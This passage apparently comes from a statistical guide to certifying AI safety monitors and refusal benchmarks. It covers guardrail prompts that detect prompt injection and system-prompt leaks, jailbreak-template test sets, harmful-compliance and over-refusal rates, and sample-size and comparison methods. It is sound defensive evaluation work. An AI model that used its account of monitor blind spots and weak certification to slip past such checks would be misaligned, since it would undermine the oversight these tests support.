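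Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction. The evaluator fixes the order of the candidates before seeing the data, tests each at the full level and stops at the first failure. This suits choosing a threshold to control a single error rate, because the order is obvious. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) scans up to 200 thresholds this way, starting from the strictest. With two error rates, the strictest threshold will usually fail on recall and end the test immediately, so the evaluator has to start from a good guess in the middle or use the two-sided range described earlier.

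The choice of test can matter more than the correction. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives, as one option, a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−2n(L − observed rate)²), where n is the number of items and L is the limit on the error rate. With no false alarms and a 1% limit, this p-value takes 14,979 harmless items to reach 5%, whereas the exact test's takes 299. On tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, Kotte certified 51 configurations at strict limits with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with a bound that uses the variance, and 80 with a betting method.

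### Certifying a monitor that gives no score

Many monitors are general-purpose language models with a system prompt telling them to answer "block" or "allow". They often provide no score, so developers can adjust the wording of the prompt but not a threshold. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to select and certify a prompt so that, with at least 90% probability, its true missed-attack rate (one minus recall) is within a chosen limit.

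Their guarantee for harmless traffic is much weaker. It says that the share of harmless items the selected prompt lets through is within ε of the best certified prompt's share, where

ε = √(2·ln(2N/δ)/b)

for N candidate prompts and b harmless items. On their largest prompt-injection dataset, with 20 prompts, 897 harmless items and δ at 10%, ε is almost 12 percentage points. On the smaller one, with 248 harmless items, it is 22 points. And since the comparison is only with other certified prompts, a pool in which every prompt blocks half of all harmless traffic would satisfy it.

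CPS, the first of their two procedures, uses an existing prompt optimiser to write 20 prompts from training data. It then uses separate certification data to calculate the exact bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate, with Bonferroni's correction. Of the prompts that are certified, it picks the one that lets the most harmless items through.

The second, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts in light of the test results. In each of 20 rounds, a language model loosens the best certified prompt and tightens the most promising uncertified one, using examples of their errors from the training data. Ordinarily this would invalidate the test, because later prompts depend on how earlier ones did on the certification data. CRISP limits the dependence with a method called Guess-and-Check:

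1. It calculates a bound from the training data, and rejects the prompt without consulting the certification data if that bound is over the limit.
2. Otherwise it checks the bound against the certification data. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, the search receives a rounded estimate, and the failure uses up part of an error budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

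Jawad and colleagues used 20% of each dataset for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. BIPIA and Deepset contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model. The other two datasets contain responses that leak a confidential system prompt or private information.

| Dataset | Training (attacks / harmless) | Certification | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 301 / 299 | 903 / 897 | 294 / 303 |
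| Deepset | 58 / 74 | 149 / 248 | 55 / 77 |
| System-prompt leaks | 53 / 40 | 140 / 138 | 52 / 40 |
| Private information | 299 / 300 | 889 / 909 | 306 / 291 |

The next table gives the missed-attack and false-alarm rates on the final test for prompt injection. A dash means the procedure certified no prompt.

| Model and limit on missed attacks | CPS, BIPIA | CRISP, BIPIA | CPS, Deepset | CRISP, Deepset |
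|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 42% | – | 2% / 17% |
| GPT-4o mini, 20% | 12% / 14% | 11% / 14% | 5% / 3% | 13% / 5% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 25% / 12% | 20% / 14% | 16% / 4% | 11% / 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10% | – | 1% / 22% | – | 4% / 6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 20% | – | 14% / 15% | 9% / 1% | 5% / 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 30% | 17% / 14% | 18% / 11% | 15% / 0% | 9% / 0% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit, including on the other two datasets, where the limit was 30%. CPS missed 21% of system-prompt leaks with 22% false alarms, while CRISP missed 8% with 40% false alarms. For private information, CPS missed 15% with 3% false alarms, and CRISP missed 22% with 4% false alarms.

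One test per setting is weak evidence for a 90% guarantee, so Jawad and colleagues also reran CRISP on 50 random re-splits of BIPIA. With a 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 of them, and the missed-attack rate on the test data was within the limit in all 49. With a 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50, and every test rate was within the limit. The missed-attack rates averaged 9% and 15%, about half the limits. The re-splits share many items, so they are not 50 independent trials, but the procedure looks cautious. This caution affects harmless users, since the prompt that missed 2% of BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o mini also blocked 42% of harmless content.

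CPS certified nothing in four of the 12 prompt-injection settings, partly because the samples were small. With Deepset's 149 attacks and a 10% limit on the miss rate, a prompt tested alone could miss nine attacks and still pass, but each prompt in a pool of 20 could miss only five.

These limits are also loose for serious harms. To certify one prompt from a pool of 20 at a 1% limit on missed attacks, it would have to catch all of 528 attacks, or miss at most one of BIPIA's 903. Learn-then-Test can already control both errors jointly for a fixed pool like that of CPS, although Jawad and colleagues leave this as an open problem. The difficulty is mostly that there are too few items. Even a prompt with no false alarms on Deepset's 248 harmless items could be certified only to a false-alarm limit of 2.1%.

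### When no threshold meets both limits

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) control the other error, false alarms. They set thresholds for three models that score emails for phishing and spam, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Their method applies the average guarantee described above to 2,000 legitimate emails, so at most 19 of these may trigger an alarm for each model. They compared it with the ordinary method, which tunes the threshold on validation data, by testing both on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones.

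| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms / recall, tuned threshold | False alarms / recall, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% / 99.6% | 0.6% / 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% / 93.8% | 0.8% / 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% / 88.7% | 0.1% / 56.4% |

Claude's false-alarm rate fell from 0.040 to 0.008, and its recall from 0.938 to 0.875. Sampling error can't explain why the tuned threshold was so far off. A threshold with a true rate of 4% would have raised about 68 false alarms on the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, when the target allowed 17. Ties are the likelier cause, because Claude gave only 11 different scores. Many emails therefore share the score at the cut-off, and a rule that flags all of them can far exceed the target rate. Much of the improvement may come from handling ties correctly, which a careful developer could do without a conformal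 method. BERT's scores are much finer, and the two methods hardly differ when applied to them.

The results also show that guaranteeing a low rate of one error can leave no threshold with an acceptable rate of the other. Suppose an evaluator wants at most 1% false alarms and at least 90% recall. BERT meets both limits easily. For Claude, the threshold with 0.8% false alarms has too little recall, and the next reported threshold, with 93.8% recall, has four times the allowed rate of false alarms. GPT-4o has the same problem, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject it at this target. Averaging GPT-4o's scores over three runs at a nonzero temperature (which makes its answers vary) produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2% at 0.5% false alarms, still below the required 90%.

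A failure to certify can mean that the monitor is not good enough or that the sample is too small. The evaluator can often tell which from the upper bound on recall. If that bound is below 90% at every threshold that might meet the false-alarm limit, a larger sample will not help, and the developers need a better monitor. If it is above 90% at any of these thresholds, the test is inconclusive and more items might settle it. When the candidates are prompts, there may also be a good one that nobody has written yet.

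Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers can make a weak system usable, but the system then answers fewer cases itself. Kotte shows that a model with an error rate μ above the limit L must withhold at least (μ − L)/(1 − L) of its answers to meet the limit on the rest. With an error rate of 24% and a limit of 10%, it must withhold at least 15.6%, and usually more, because no score separates errors from correct answers perfectly.

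### When calibration data differ from deployment data

The average guarantee assumes that the calibration and deployment items are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The high-probability methods make the slightly stronger assumption that all items are independent draws from the same source.

Bista and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by calibrating thresholds on legitimate emails from one collection and testing them on another. With a target of 1%, BERT's false-alarm rate reached 2.1% in one direction and GPT-4o's reached 1.7% in the other, while Claude met the target in both. Kotte found worse results when moving thresholds between datasets on which the models' error rates exceeded the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and a common method of adjusting the threshold as new data arrive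 missed it just as often.

If the two distributions differ, the average false-alarm rate is at most L + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between them (the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event). This bound is seldom useful when the limit L is 1%, because an ε of one percentage point already doubles it. In the email study, a simple classifier could identify which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy. If the two collections are equally common, that accuracy implies an ε of at least 95 percentage points. The actual false-alarm rates rose far less because they depend only on how much the monitor's scores differ between the collections, not on every difference between the emails.

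Methods such as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extend the average guarantee to data that are not exchangeable, but they require knowing or estimating how the data differ. A simpler precaution is to calibrate on recent harmless traffic and recalibrate after every change to the monitor. Keeping calibration current is harder for harmful items, because attackers can change their prompts once they learn what the monitor catches.

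Formal verification avoids the assumption by proving that a property holds for every input in a region. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, drew boxes around the internal representations of known toxic texts in three classifiers and checked whether any point inside would escape detection. Every configuration of boxes contained such points. But the boxes also cover representations that may not correspond to any real text, and the method can't recover a prompt from a point, so it doesn't estimate how often a real harmful prompt would get through.

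## Related prompts, repeated answers and comparisons between systems

Every sample size so far assumes that the test items are independent. In real test sets they often aren't, because evaluators write many variations of a prompt or record several answers to it. A monitor that misses one version of a request will probably miss similar versions too, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

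### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 prompts from 100 templates, ten from each. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a template. It is 0 if prompts from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m prompts per template, the variance of the estimated error rate is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

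design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

The 1 in the design effect is a prompt's own variance, and the remaining term is its covariance with the m − 1 other prompts from its template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would provide as much information.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size of the 1,000 prompts |
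|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 110 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

Adding variations of the same templates soon stops helping. However many prompts the evaluator makes from 100 templates, the effective sample size can't exceed 100/ρ, or 333 if ρ is 0.3.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for groups of related questions. The last column below gives the ρ implied by the difference between the two standard errors if all groups are the same size.

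| Benchmark | Questions per group | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (questions about a passage) | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| MGSM (maths problems, each in several languages) | 10 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 16 | 3.05 | 0.5 |

Benchmarks that software generates from rules can be much more repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per rule and a ρ of about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark gives only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. These four benchmarks test ability, but safety prompts generated from templates could easily be just as repetitive.

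For rare errors, the correction can change whether a monitor passes. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts from 100 templates. If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate would be 0.30%. With a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size is 270 and the bound rises to 1.1%, which just exceeds a 1% limit. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a first approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own error rate. That model gives a bound of 0.69%, so the approximation is too strict here.

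The evaluator had to assume a value of ρ for both bounds, because a test without errors gives no information about how errors cluster. To get a bound that holds for any ρ, the evaluator can count templates instead of prompts. With no false alarms on 100 templates, the upper bound is 2.95%, the same as for 100 independent items.

When a test produces errors, the evaluator can measure the clustering directly. Miller's clustered standard error takes each pair of questions from the same group, multiplies their deviations from the mean, and adds these products to the ordinary variance. Another method is a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. Mixed-effects models are a third option, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*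 (2026) points out that a simple one uses a single figure for the clustering in all groups, while Miller's method still works if some groups are more repetitive than others.

### Separate corrections for harmful and harmless items

Harmful and harmless items often come from different sources. An evaluator might build the harmful set from a few dozen jailbreak templates (wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards) and sample the harmless set from ordinary traffic, with one request per user.

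The earlier plan, with 298 harmful and 3,020 harmless items, gave a good monitor about a 90% chance of passing. If the harmful items come from 30 templates and ρ is 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 81 independent items. The power of the recall test then falls from 95% to roughly 42%, while that of the false-alarm test stays at 94%. Adding more variations of each template can't fix this, because 30 templates are never equivalent to more than 100 independent items at this ρ. The evaluator needs at least 90 templates, or about 110 if each provides ten prompts.

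Calculating one design effect for both sets together would greatly overstate the clustering. A monitor that flags 95% of harmful items and 0.5% of harmless ones gives nearly uniform results within each set and opposite results between them. If the sets were equally large, the pooled calculation would give a ρ of about 0.9 even if neither set had any clustering. For this reason, *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, calculates the design effect separately within each group of prompts.

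### More prompts or more answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Let x be the chance that a particular prompt gets a harmful answer. The harmful compliance rate, μ, is the average of x over all prompts. The variance of a single result has two parts:

- B, the variance of x between prompts
- W, the average of x(1 − x), which is the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt

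They add up to μ(1 − μ), and B's share of the total is ρ. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

(B + W/K) / n

Adding prompts reduces every term of the variance, whereas adding answers per prompt reduces only W/K. Doubling the number of prompts halves the variance, while going from one answer per prompt to two reduces it by (1 − ρ)/2, which is 25% if ρ is 0.5. For a fixed total number of answers, N, the variance is (K·B + W)/N, which is lowest when K is 1. New prompts are therefore at least as good as repeats if both cost the same.

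Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs c₁, and generating and grading one answer costs c₂, the number of answers per prompt that gives the lowest variance for a given budget is

K = √( (W/B) · (c₁/c₂) )

If a prompt costs 100 times as much as an answer, the best K is 10 when ρ is 0.5 and about 3 when ρ is 0.9.

Repeated answers to the same prompt can add very little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times, and on one dataset the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Answers to the same prompt were less correlated in *Who Gets Named* (ρ = 0.258), but its 2,400 answers, 20 to each of 120 prompts, were still worth only 407 independent ones.

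Miller advises against removing W by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most likely words. Doing so can move the variance into B, which repeated answers don't reduce. In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at normal temperature. At zero temperature, each x becomes either 0 or 1, and B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Changing the temperature can also change the error rate, so the evaluator should use the setting that customers will get.

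The evaluator also has to decide whether to certify the share of prompts with a problem or the share of answers with a problem. Kaur discusses a published test that scored five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 of the prompts. The share of prompts with a problem has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of answers with a problem matters more to users, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 bad answers among the 1,640.

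### How unstable are refusals?

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers in total. An automated judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had answers with different labels. Some of these differences are probably the judge's errors, since two judges disagreed on 11% of the answers that both labelled.

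Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. The share of prompts with more than one label rose from 9.5% at temperature 0 to 19.6% at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that the remaining variation at temperature 0 may come from rounding differences in the graphics processors.

Larsen also checked how often a few answers, drawn at random from the 20, gave the same majority label as all 20:

| Answers per prompt | Agreement with the majority of 20 |
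|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

Larsen concludes that evaluators should use at least three answers per prompt. This is good advice for classifying individual prompts, but not necessarily for estimating an error rate. One answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the share of answers that are harmful, and the errors on individual prompts largely average out. A majority vote can make the estimate worse. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, the majority of three answers will be harmful only 2.8% of the time. An evaluator who collects three answers should therefore count all of them instead of taking the majority.

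Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used fewer prompts and many more answers. Four models answered 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. A shallow test took three answers per prompt at temperature 0. A deep test took 100 answers at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. These are the results at temperature 0 for two of the models:

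| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow safety score (1 is best) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Deep test: any failure | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Deep test: harmful answers only | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences between models. The difference between GPT-OSS and Gemma in the deep test looks real, but the smaller number of answers can't explain why it didn't appear in the shallow test. The shallow score gives full marks for a safe answer, half marks for failing to refuse clearly, and none for harmful or incoherent text. Scored this way, the deep test's answers would average about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Taking three answers instead of 100 to the same prompts adds less than two points of random error and does not shift the average. Something else, perhaps the grading, probably differed between the two tests.

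Broadwater also found that the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. But they estimate the failure rate only for those 90 prompts, which could still be far from the rate for other prompts of the same kind. Treating Gemma's 9,000 answers as independent would give a margin of ±0.8 points on its 19.5% failure rate. If ρ is 0.5, the 9,000 answers are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and the margin is nearly ±6 points. Broadwater warns that correlated answers would make such margins too narrow, and resamples whole prompts when comparing temperatures.

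Both studies used only harmful prompts, so neither estimates ρ for harmless ones. An evaluator would need that estimate to plan a test of over-refusal.

### Differences between benchmarks

A benchmark is itself a kind of cluster, because its designers chose the topics, wording and rule for what counts as harmful. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine studies of a diagnostic test from different hospitals. Their standard tool is the bivariate random-effects model from *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures* (Reitsma, Glas and colleagues, 2005).

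Applied to a monitor, the model treats each benchmark as a study with its own true recall, rᵢ, and its own true false-alarm rate, fᵢ. It has two levels:

1. Within benchmark i, the number of flagged harmful items follows a binomial distribution with rate rᵢ, and the number of flagged harmless items follows one with rate fᵢ.
2. Across benchmarks, logit rᵢ and logit fᵢ follow a joint normal distribution with two means, two standard deviations (τ₁ and τ₀) and a correlation.

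Recall and false alarm rates can be positively or negatively correlated across benchmarks. If some benchmarks use more alarming language than others, a monitor will flag more of both their harmful and their harmless items, so recall and false alarms will rise together. If some benchmarks are easier, they will have higher recall and fewer false alarms. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation*, a review of AI systems that look for lesions in dental scans, found the second pattern, with a correlation of 0.62 between sensitivity and specificity.

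With k benchmarks of n harmful items each, the variance of the estimated mean of logit recall is about

τ₁²/k + 1/(k·n·r(1 − r))

Adding items to the benchmarks shrinks only the second term. With only one benchmark, all of τ₁² remains however many items that benchmark has, and the evaluator can't estimate τ₁ because that requires at least two benchmarks.

Suppose the running example's monitor has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate on a typical benchmark, and both standard deviations are 0.9, about the same as in the dental review. Its recall would then fall between about 77% and 99% on 95% of benchmarks. It would have about a 62% chance of meeting both limits on a new benchmark if the two rates vary independently, and a 58% to 78% chance if they are correlated. A test on a single benchmark could not measure this variation, even with a million items.

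Riley, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) give a medical example in *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies*. Eleven studies with a total of 2,323 children tested the same brand of ear thermometer, with the same threshold for fever and the same reference method. The average sensitivity was 65% and the average specificity 98%. For a new population, the 95% prediction interval for sensitivity ran from 21% to 94%, and the chance that both rates would exceed 80% was 19%. The largest study had 425 children with fever, enough to measure its own sensitivity to within about five percentage points, but its result is a weak guide to sensitivity at other hospitals.

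The bivariate model needs more benchmarks than most evaluators have. *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies* (Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues, 2015) shows that it often can't produce an estimate when there are few studies or many zero counts. It failed when fitted to seven studies of scans for appendicitis, four of which had 100% specificity. Safety benchmarks on which a monitor raises no false alarms would cause the same problem. In such cases, Takwoingi and colleagues recommend two separate random-effects models, one for each rate, which don't estimate the correlation between the two rates.

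An evaluator with a budget for 3,000 harmful items would therefore learn more about average recall from 300 items in each of ten benchmarks than from 3,000 in one. Using ten benchmarks would also show how much recall varies between them, although it wouldn't reduce that variation. This assumes that the benchmarks resemble a random sample of the settings where the monitor will work, which is hard to check.

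### Two systems on the same items

Developers can compare a new version of a system with the old one by running both on the same items. This removes much of the noise, because an item that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. Only the items on which the two versions differ provide evidence of a change. McNemar's test counts the items that only the new version gets wrong and those that only the old version gets wrong. If the versions are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to be of either kind.

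Suppose the old version of a model refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless requests and the new version refuses 45. If 20 requests changed from answered to refused and 5 changed from refused to answered, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.004. If 40 changed to refused and 25 changed to answered, the totals are the same but the p-value is 0.08. The evaluator therefore has to keep the result for each request as well as the totals.

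The evaluator runs the test twice, once on the harmful items and once on the harmless ones. Let ψ be the share of items on which the versions differ, and δ the true difference between their error rates. The number of items needed for a one-sided test is

n = [z₁₋α·√ψ + z₁₋β·√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

When both versions are tested on the same items, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points at the 5% level with 90% power takes about 470 items if the result changes between versions on 5% of them, 950 if it changes on 10% and 1,900 if it changes on 20%. Testing each version on a separate sample would take about 3,200 items per version if the two error rates were 20% and 23%.

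A pilot can estimate the share that changes. Without one, a rough guess is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. This guess is based on *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on ability benchmarks and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to this value.

Repeated answers help more when comparing two systems than when testing one. Pairing results by prompt cancels much of the variance between prompts, so most of the remaining variance often comes from randomness in the answers. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be significant with an unpaired test, 8 points with a paired test, and 2 to 4 points with a paired test that averages many answers per problem. McNemar's test requires each result to be right or wrong,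 so an evaluator who averages answers has to replace it with a test on the average difference per prompt.

When every model answers every prompt, as in *Who Gets Named*, similarity between answers to the same prompt makes the comparison more precise, so widening the margin of error by the ordinary design effect would correct it in the wrong direction. If the prompts come from templates, though, the differences between models may cluster by template, and Miller gives a clustered standard error for this case.

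### Better on one error and no worse on the other

A developer may want to claim that a new version complies with fewer harmful requests and does not refuse more harmless ones. McNemar's test can support the first part of this claim but not the second, because a non-significant difference in refusals may only mean that the sample was small.

The second half needs a non-inferiority test. The evaluator fixes a margin in advance, such as 3 percentage points, and concludes that the new version is no worse if the 95% upper bound on the increase in its error rate is below the margin. An equivalence test is stricter and requires the whole 90% interval for the change to lie between −3 and +3 points. With margin M and a true increase of δ, the non-inferiority test needs about

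n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)²·ψ / (M − δ)²

If the true rates are equal, testing against a 3-point margin with 90% power requires 476 items when 5% of items change outcome, and 952 when 10% do.

Both halves of the claim have to succeed, so each test can use the full 5% level, and the joint power is again the product of the two powers. Using the full level is valid only if the developer says beforehand which error will improve. A developer who would accept an improvement in either error has two chances to succeed and should split the 5% between the two versions of the claim.

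*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusually careful paired design to test whether a way of running language models faster also makes them comply with more harmful requests. Its main test set has 472 harmful requests, each presented plainly and in two jailbreak templates. The paper compares each faster model with the original using the exact McNemar test, corrected for 21 comparisons across seven models, and treats a change as equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lies within ±3 points.

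They also measured how much the results vary between runs of the same model. They ran each original model four more times with the requests in a different order, which gave 84 comparisons of a model with itself. Although the models always output their most likely words, up to 12.5% of the labels changed between runs. Most of these changes cancelled out, and the largest net change in harmful compliance was 2.75 points. Four of the 84 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, almost exactly the number expected by chance, so the test seems to handle this noise correctly.

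If 12.5% of labels change at random between runs, a 3-point margin is hard to meet with 472 requests. The 90% interval extends about 2.7 points on either side of the observed change, so a version identical to the original would pass only if the observed change were within about 0.3 points of zero. That would happen about 16% of the time. If 4% of labels change, which is closer to what most of the models showed under one of the jailbreak templates, the chance of passing is about 89%. An evaluator could find out which situation applies by rerunning the original model once before the comparison.

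Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues later added 889 new requests and set the analysis plan before generating any answers. They required the upper end of the 90% interval to be below +3 points to show non-inferiority. If 10% of labels change and the true rates are equal, this test has about 88% power with 889 requests and 66% with 472. The new test is also better evidence because they had chosen the margin for the main test after seeing results from two models.

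The margin has to suit the error rate. A rise of 3 percentage points may be tolerable for a model that already complies with 40% of jailbreak requests, but it would give a monitor with a 0.5% false-alarm rate seven times as many false alarms. A margin of half a point would suit that monitor better. If the verdict changes on 1% of items, testing with that margin would take about 3,400 harmless items, more than the 3,020 in the plan for certifying the monitor against a fixed limit.

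A non-inferiority test is also a poor substitute for a fixed limit when a developer releases many updates. Each update could be slightly worse than the one before and still pass, so ten updates with a 3-point margin could in principle raise the error rate by almost 30 points. Comparing every update with the same original version, or testing each one against the fixed limits, would prevent this.

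## Experiments with refusal benchmarks and safety monitors

The plan for the running example needs about 300 harmful and 3,000 harmless items. Most public refusal benchmarks have too few items of at least one kind, which limits what an evaluator can conclude from them, however well a model does.

### What the benchmarks can resolve

*XSTest* (2023) is one of the oldest of these benchmarks. It has 250 handwritten harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as the question about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful counterparts. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). JailbreakBench has 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and *The Safety Operator* (2026) adds 200 pairs written by a language model.

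Some prompt sets cover only one kind of error. HEx-PHI, described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), has 30 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. The test set from *FalseReject* (2025) has about 1,100 prompts that human annotators judged to look sensitive but be safe to answer.

For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) produced a much larger set by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones. It has about 80,000 harmless prompts, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and a separate set of about 600 toxic prompts. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) wrote another set of pairs for *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, with 270 harmful instructions for a hospital robot and a harmless version of each.

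| Test set | Items | Lowest rate an evaluator can certify | Smallest gap that can be significant | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, each side | 100 | 2.95% | 6.0 points | 8.8 points |
| XSTest, harmful | 200 | 1.49% | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| XSTest, harmless | 250 | 1.19% | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Hospital robot, each side | 270 | 1.10% | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| JailbreakBench with added pairs, each side | 300 | 0.99% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
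| HEx-PHI, harmful | 330 | 0.90% | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| OR-Bench, toxic | 655 | 0.46% | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| OR-Bench, hard harmless | about 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| FalseReject, harmless | about 1,100 | 0.27% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| OR-Bench, all harmless | 80,359 | 0.004% | 0.007 | 0.3 |

The third column is the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate for a model that makes no errors. The last two columns compare two models on the same prompts with McNemar's test. If the models disagree on six prompts and the same model is wrong each time, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%. With five prompts it is 6.3%, so a gap of fewer than six prompts cannot be significant at the 5% level. The last column assumes that the models' results differ on 10% of the prompts, with each model wrong on some of them.

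XSTest is too small to certify a 1% limit on either error. JailbreakBench with the added pairs is just large enough, provided the model makes no mistakes. A developer might want a 0.1% limit on harmful compliance for the most serious harms, but that requires 2,995 harmful prompts, far more than any of these sets contains.

Researchers sometimes reduce statistical power further by using only part of a benchmark. *OPIUM* used 318 of FalseReject's 1,100 test prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fully answered 38.99% of these with standard steering and 41.01% with the paper's method. This difference of about six prompts could be significant only if no prompt changed in the other direction.

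The 0.004% for the whole of OR-Bench is not achievable in practice. Many of its prompts are related, because the language model wrote up to five from each harmful one, and a few are mislabelled. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed their automated check, or about 1,400, could be toxic. A model that rightly refused all of these would seem to have an over-refusal rate of 1.8%.

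*RSafe* (2025) reports that WildGuardTest, a common test set for monitors, has 1,725 annotated items, but that total alone isn't enough to bound either error rate.

### An audit of 21 models

For their audit, published in May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas collected over 7 million responses from the 21 open-weight models. Besides OR-Bench and XSTest, they used ToxiGen, which has about 125,000 toxic and 125,000 harmless prompts about demographic groups, and BOLD, which has 7,201 harmless prompts. The models always generated the most likely next word. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, each judged the responses, and the main results use Llama's judgments.

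These are the OR-Bench results for four of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, taking 655 as the number of toxic prompts.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate | Harmful answers | 95% upper bound on harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | about 2 | 0.96% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | about 1 | 0.72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | about 195 | 33% |
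| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 0 | 0.46% |

The four over-refusal rates are clearly different, since the widest margin of error is ±0.22 points. The harmful compliance rates of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon-3-7B do not differ significantly, because they are only one or two answers apart. In the full results, nine of the 21 models gave between zero and three harmful answers, and there is no good evidence that any of them is safer than another. The lowest rate that differs significantly from zero is Bllossom-8B's 0.90%, or about six answers, and even that would not be significant after correcting for the number of models compared.

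An evaluator could still certify some of the four models. With 655 toxic prompts and a 1% limit, a model can give at most two harmful answers and be certified, so Llama-3-8B would just pass and Llama-3.1-8B, with three, would fail. If over-refusal also had to be below 1%, only Qwen-2.5-7B would pass.

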